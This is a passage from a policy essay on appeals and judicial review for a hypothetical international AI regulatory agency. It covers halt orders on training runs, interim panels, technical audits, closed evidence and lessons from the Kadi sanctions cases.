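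A developer that proves its case may still not get paid. If its losses were $3 billion and the agency's annual budget were $500 million, the award would be worth little unless the member states had guaranteed it.

### Whether review would help violators

A developer might appeal against a halt order just to finish training before the ruling. Bray considers this kind of tactic the main reason for interim orders, because one party can use the delay to leave the court without a useful remedy. The tactic works only if an appeal suspends the order, so it fails where the rule above keeps the order in force.

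Delay can help the agency too, since it could stall the review until the halted model was obsolete. A panel can protect both sides by preferring reversible measures. A developer can resume a paused run from a saved copy, but not after the agency has deleted the model. A pause can therefore take effect at once, while deletion should normally wait for the final ruling.

### Whether judges could assess the evidence

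Generalist judges have struggled with technical evidence in other fields. In 2010, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma criticised the International Court of Justice, on which they sat, for deciding a dispute about pollution from a pulp mill without appointing its own experts. One established way to help judges is in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets tribunals seat two or more non-voting scientific or technical experts beside them.

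*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes another solution, in which courts rely on technical audits. The paper is about government agencies that use AI to make decisions, but the method would also work for an agency that regulates AI. Specialists would examine the technology, and judges would focus on whether the audit was sound. The affected company could still win by pointing to a specific flaw the audit missed.

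This gives whoever chooses the auditors a lot of influence, so the panel, not the agency, should appoint them. Technical evidence about a model is also easier to check than the allegations against Kadi, because an auditor can rerun a disputed test on a saved copy of the model, while nobody could repeat a meeting that may have taken place in a Sarajevo bank. It is harder to determine what the result implies about future harm, and experts may disagree about that as much as judges do.

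### Whether closed evidence would make review empty

When the agency withholds evidence from a developer, the developer cannot answer it, and a reviewer who hears only the agency's side may believe too much of it. This problem is most serious for a chip ban, which can ruin a company. The agency should have to support such a ban with evidence that the company, or at least its outside lawyers and experts, can examine.

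Closed evidence is more acceptable at the start of a case, when the agency orders an inspection, than at the end. The purpose of an inspection is to replace a suspicion with evidence. Once inspectors have counted the chips and read the training records, the agency can defend its next decision with its own findings rather than the original tip.

Under the MIRI draft, governments would have a weak case for refusing to show intelligence to a closed panel, because the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Letting three vetted panel members also read the same file adds little risk. If a government gives its intelligence to nobody, the agency has no evidence to rely on.

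### Whether powerful states would obey

The United States or China might ignore a ruling against it. The Kadi litigation suggests that a reviewer's influence depends less on formal rank than on whether the organization needs the reviewer's cooperation. Hovell (2016) points out in *Kadi* that the UN General Assembly, the Secretary-General and human rights experts had criticised the sanctions procedure for years with little effect. The European courts succeeded because they could open an "EU-sized hole in the sanctions net".

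Courts in countries that make AI chips or host large data centres would have similar influence over an AI agency, while courts in other countries would have almost none. The agency's own reviewer can avoid part of the problem if its rulings bind the agency and not the states, because a government has nothing to disobey when an order expires or the agency sends no inspectors.

Review cannot stop a powerful state from defying a justified order, or from punishing a company on its own after the agency has dropped the case. But an agency without review would control such a state no better, and it would leave everyone else unprotected.

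### Whether review would legitimise too much power

The most fundamental objection is that fair hearings could make people accept an agency that should not exist. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, described a growing but still disunited body of administrative law for global institutions, which they hoped would make bodies like the Security Council and the World Bank more accountable. Kuo (2010), in *Taming governance with legality?*, critically examined the further expectation that such law will give global governance legitimacy, and how that expectation has changed what legitimacy means.

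Some evidence suggests that rules granting strong powers are more likely to include formal safeguards. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules on misinformation around the world, found that 70 per cent of those that empower authorities to determine what is true expressly provide for judicial review or appeal (68 of 97), compared with 40 per cent of the others (96 of 240). Legislators may add review because such powers are dangerous, or more detailed laws may simply be more likely to contain both. According to the survey, a right of review does not by itself make an authority accountable.

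An appeal clause does not justify creating an AI agency. Governments and voters, not a reviewer, must decide whether the risks of AI justify the agency's powers. But once an agency has those powers, refusing to review its decisions protects nobody. Review could strengthen the case for abolishing the agency if published rulings showed that many of its orders were wrong. For that, the reviewer must be able to rule that the agency has exceeded its mandate. Critics would be right to distrust a reviewer that could correct only small procedural errors.

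### A quick panel, a full appeal and outside courts

No single model is both fast and thorough, so an agency could combine several. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest some rules for a supervisor who can stop work inside an AI company, including a fast right of appeal and a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

For the hypothetical halt order, the agency could stop the run for seven days on its own authority. A standing panel of one lawyer and two engineers would then apply the interim rule, and the order would lapse unless the panel extended it. Suppose the panel accepts the figures of 30 per cent and $10 million and extends the order for 30 days. Two weeks later, new tests reduce the chance that the order is right to 10 per cent. Suspending the order now has an expected cost of $1 million a day, while enforcing it has an expected cost of $1.8 million a day, so the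 panel lifts it without waiting for the appeal. Bray recommends this kind of learning, since a judge can limit an interim order to a day, a week or a month and revise it as evidence arrives.

Automatic expiry gives the agency a reason to produce its evidence quickly, but it could be dangerous if the panel had vacancies. An AI agency would need substitute panel members already appointed, so that a dispute like the 2026 deadlock over UN committee chairs did not cause a justified halt to expire.

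A separate tribunal would hear the full appeal, ideally within about three months, and make its own findings of fact. Its members should not have sat on the panel, because people tend to defend their first judgment. Some developers would settle before then. Bray notes that an early ruling shows the parties how a judge sees the case and often leads to a deal. A developer might accept closer monitoring in return for permission to continue. But a small company might accept bad terms because it cannot afford to leave its chips idle for three months.

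Outside courts would be the last resort. Hovell thinks they should defer to an organization whose own review offers equivalent protection. An AI agency's tribunal that saw the closed evidence and could annul decisions would have a better claim to deference than the UN Ombudsperson had, unless the agency's council could veto its rulings. Outside courts also cannot fix the agency's procedure themselves. Arslanian observes in *Great Accountability Should Accompany Great Power* that the court in the first Kadi appeal left the EU institutions, not the Security Council, to remedy the lack of due process.

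These stages protect people from the agency's orders, but not from its failure to act. A neighbouring country, for example, might believe that the agency had ignored a dangerous training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent record and review of decisions not to act. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. An ombudsman would suit such complaints because it can accept them from people the agency has not targeted and can inspect the files. It could recommend that the agency reconsider, but the agency and the panel would still decide whether to halt a run.

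The arrangement would depend on who can dismiss the reviewers and who pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own supervisor. For an international agency, the greater danger is a hostile government, as the UN Ombudsperson's insecure contract and budget suggest. Member states could reduce this danger by giving panel members single fixed terms and paying several years of their budget in advance.
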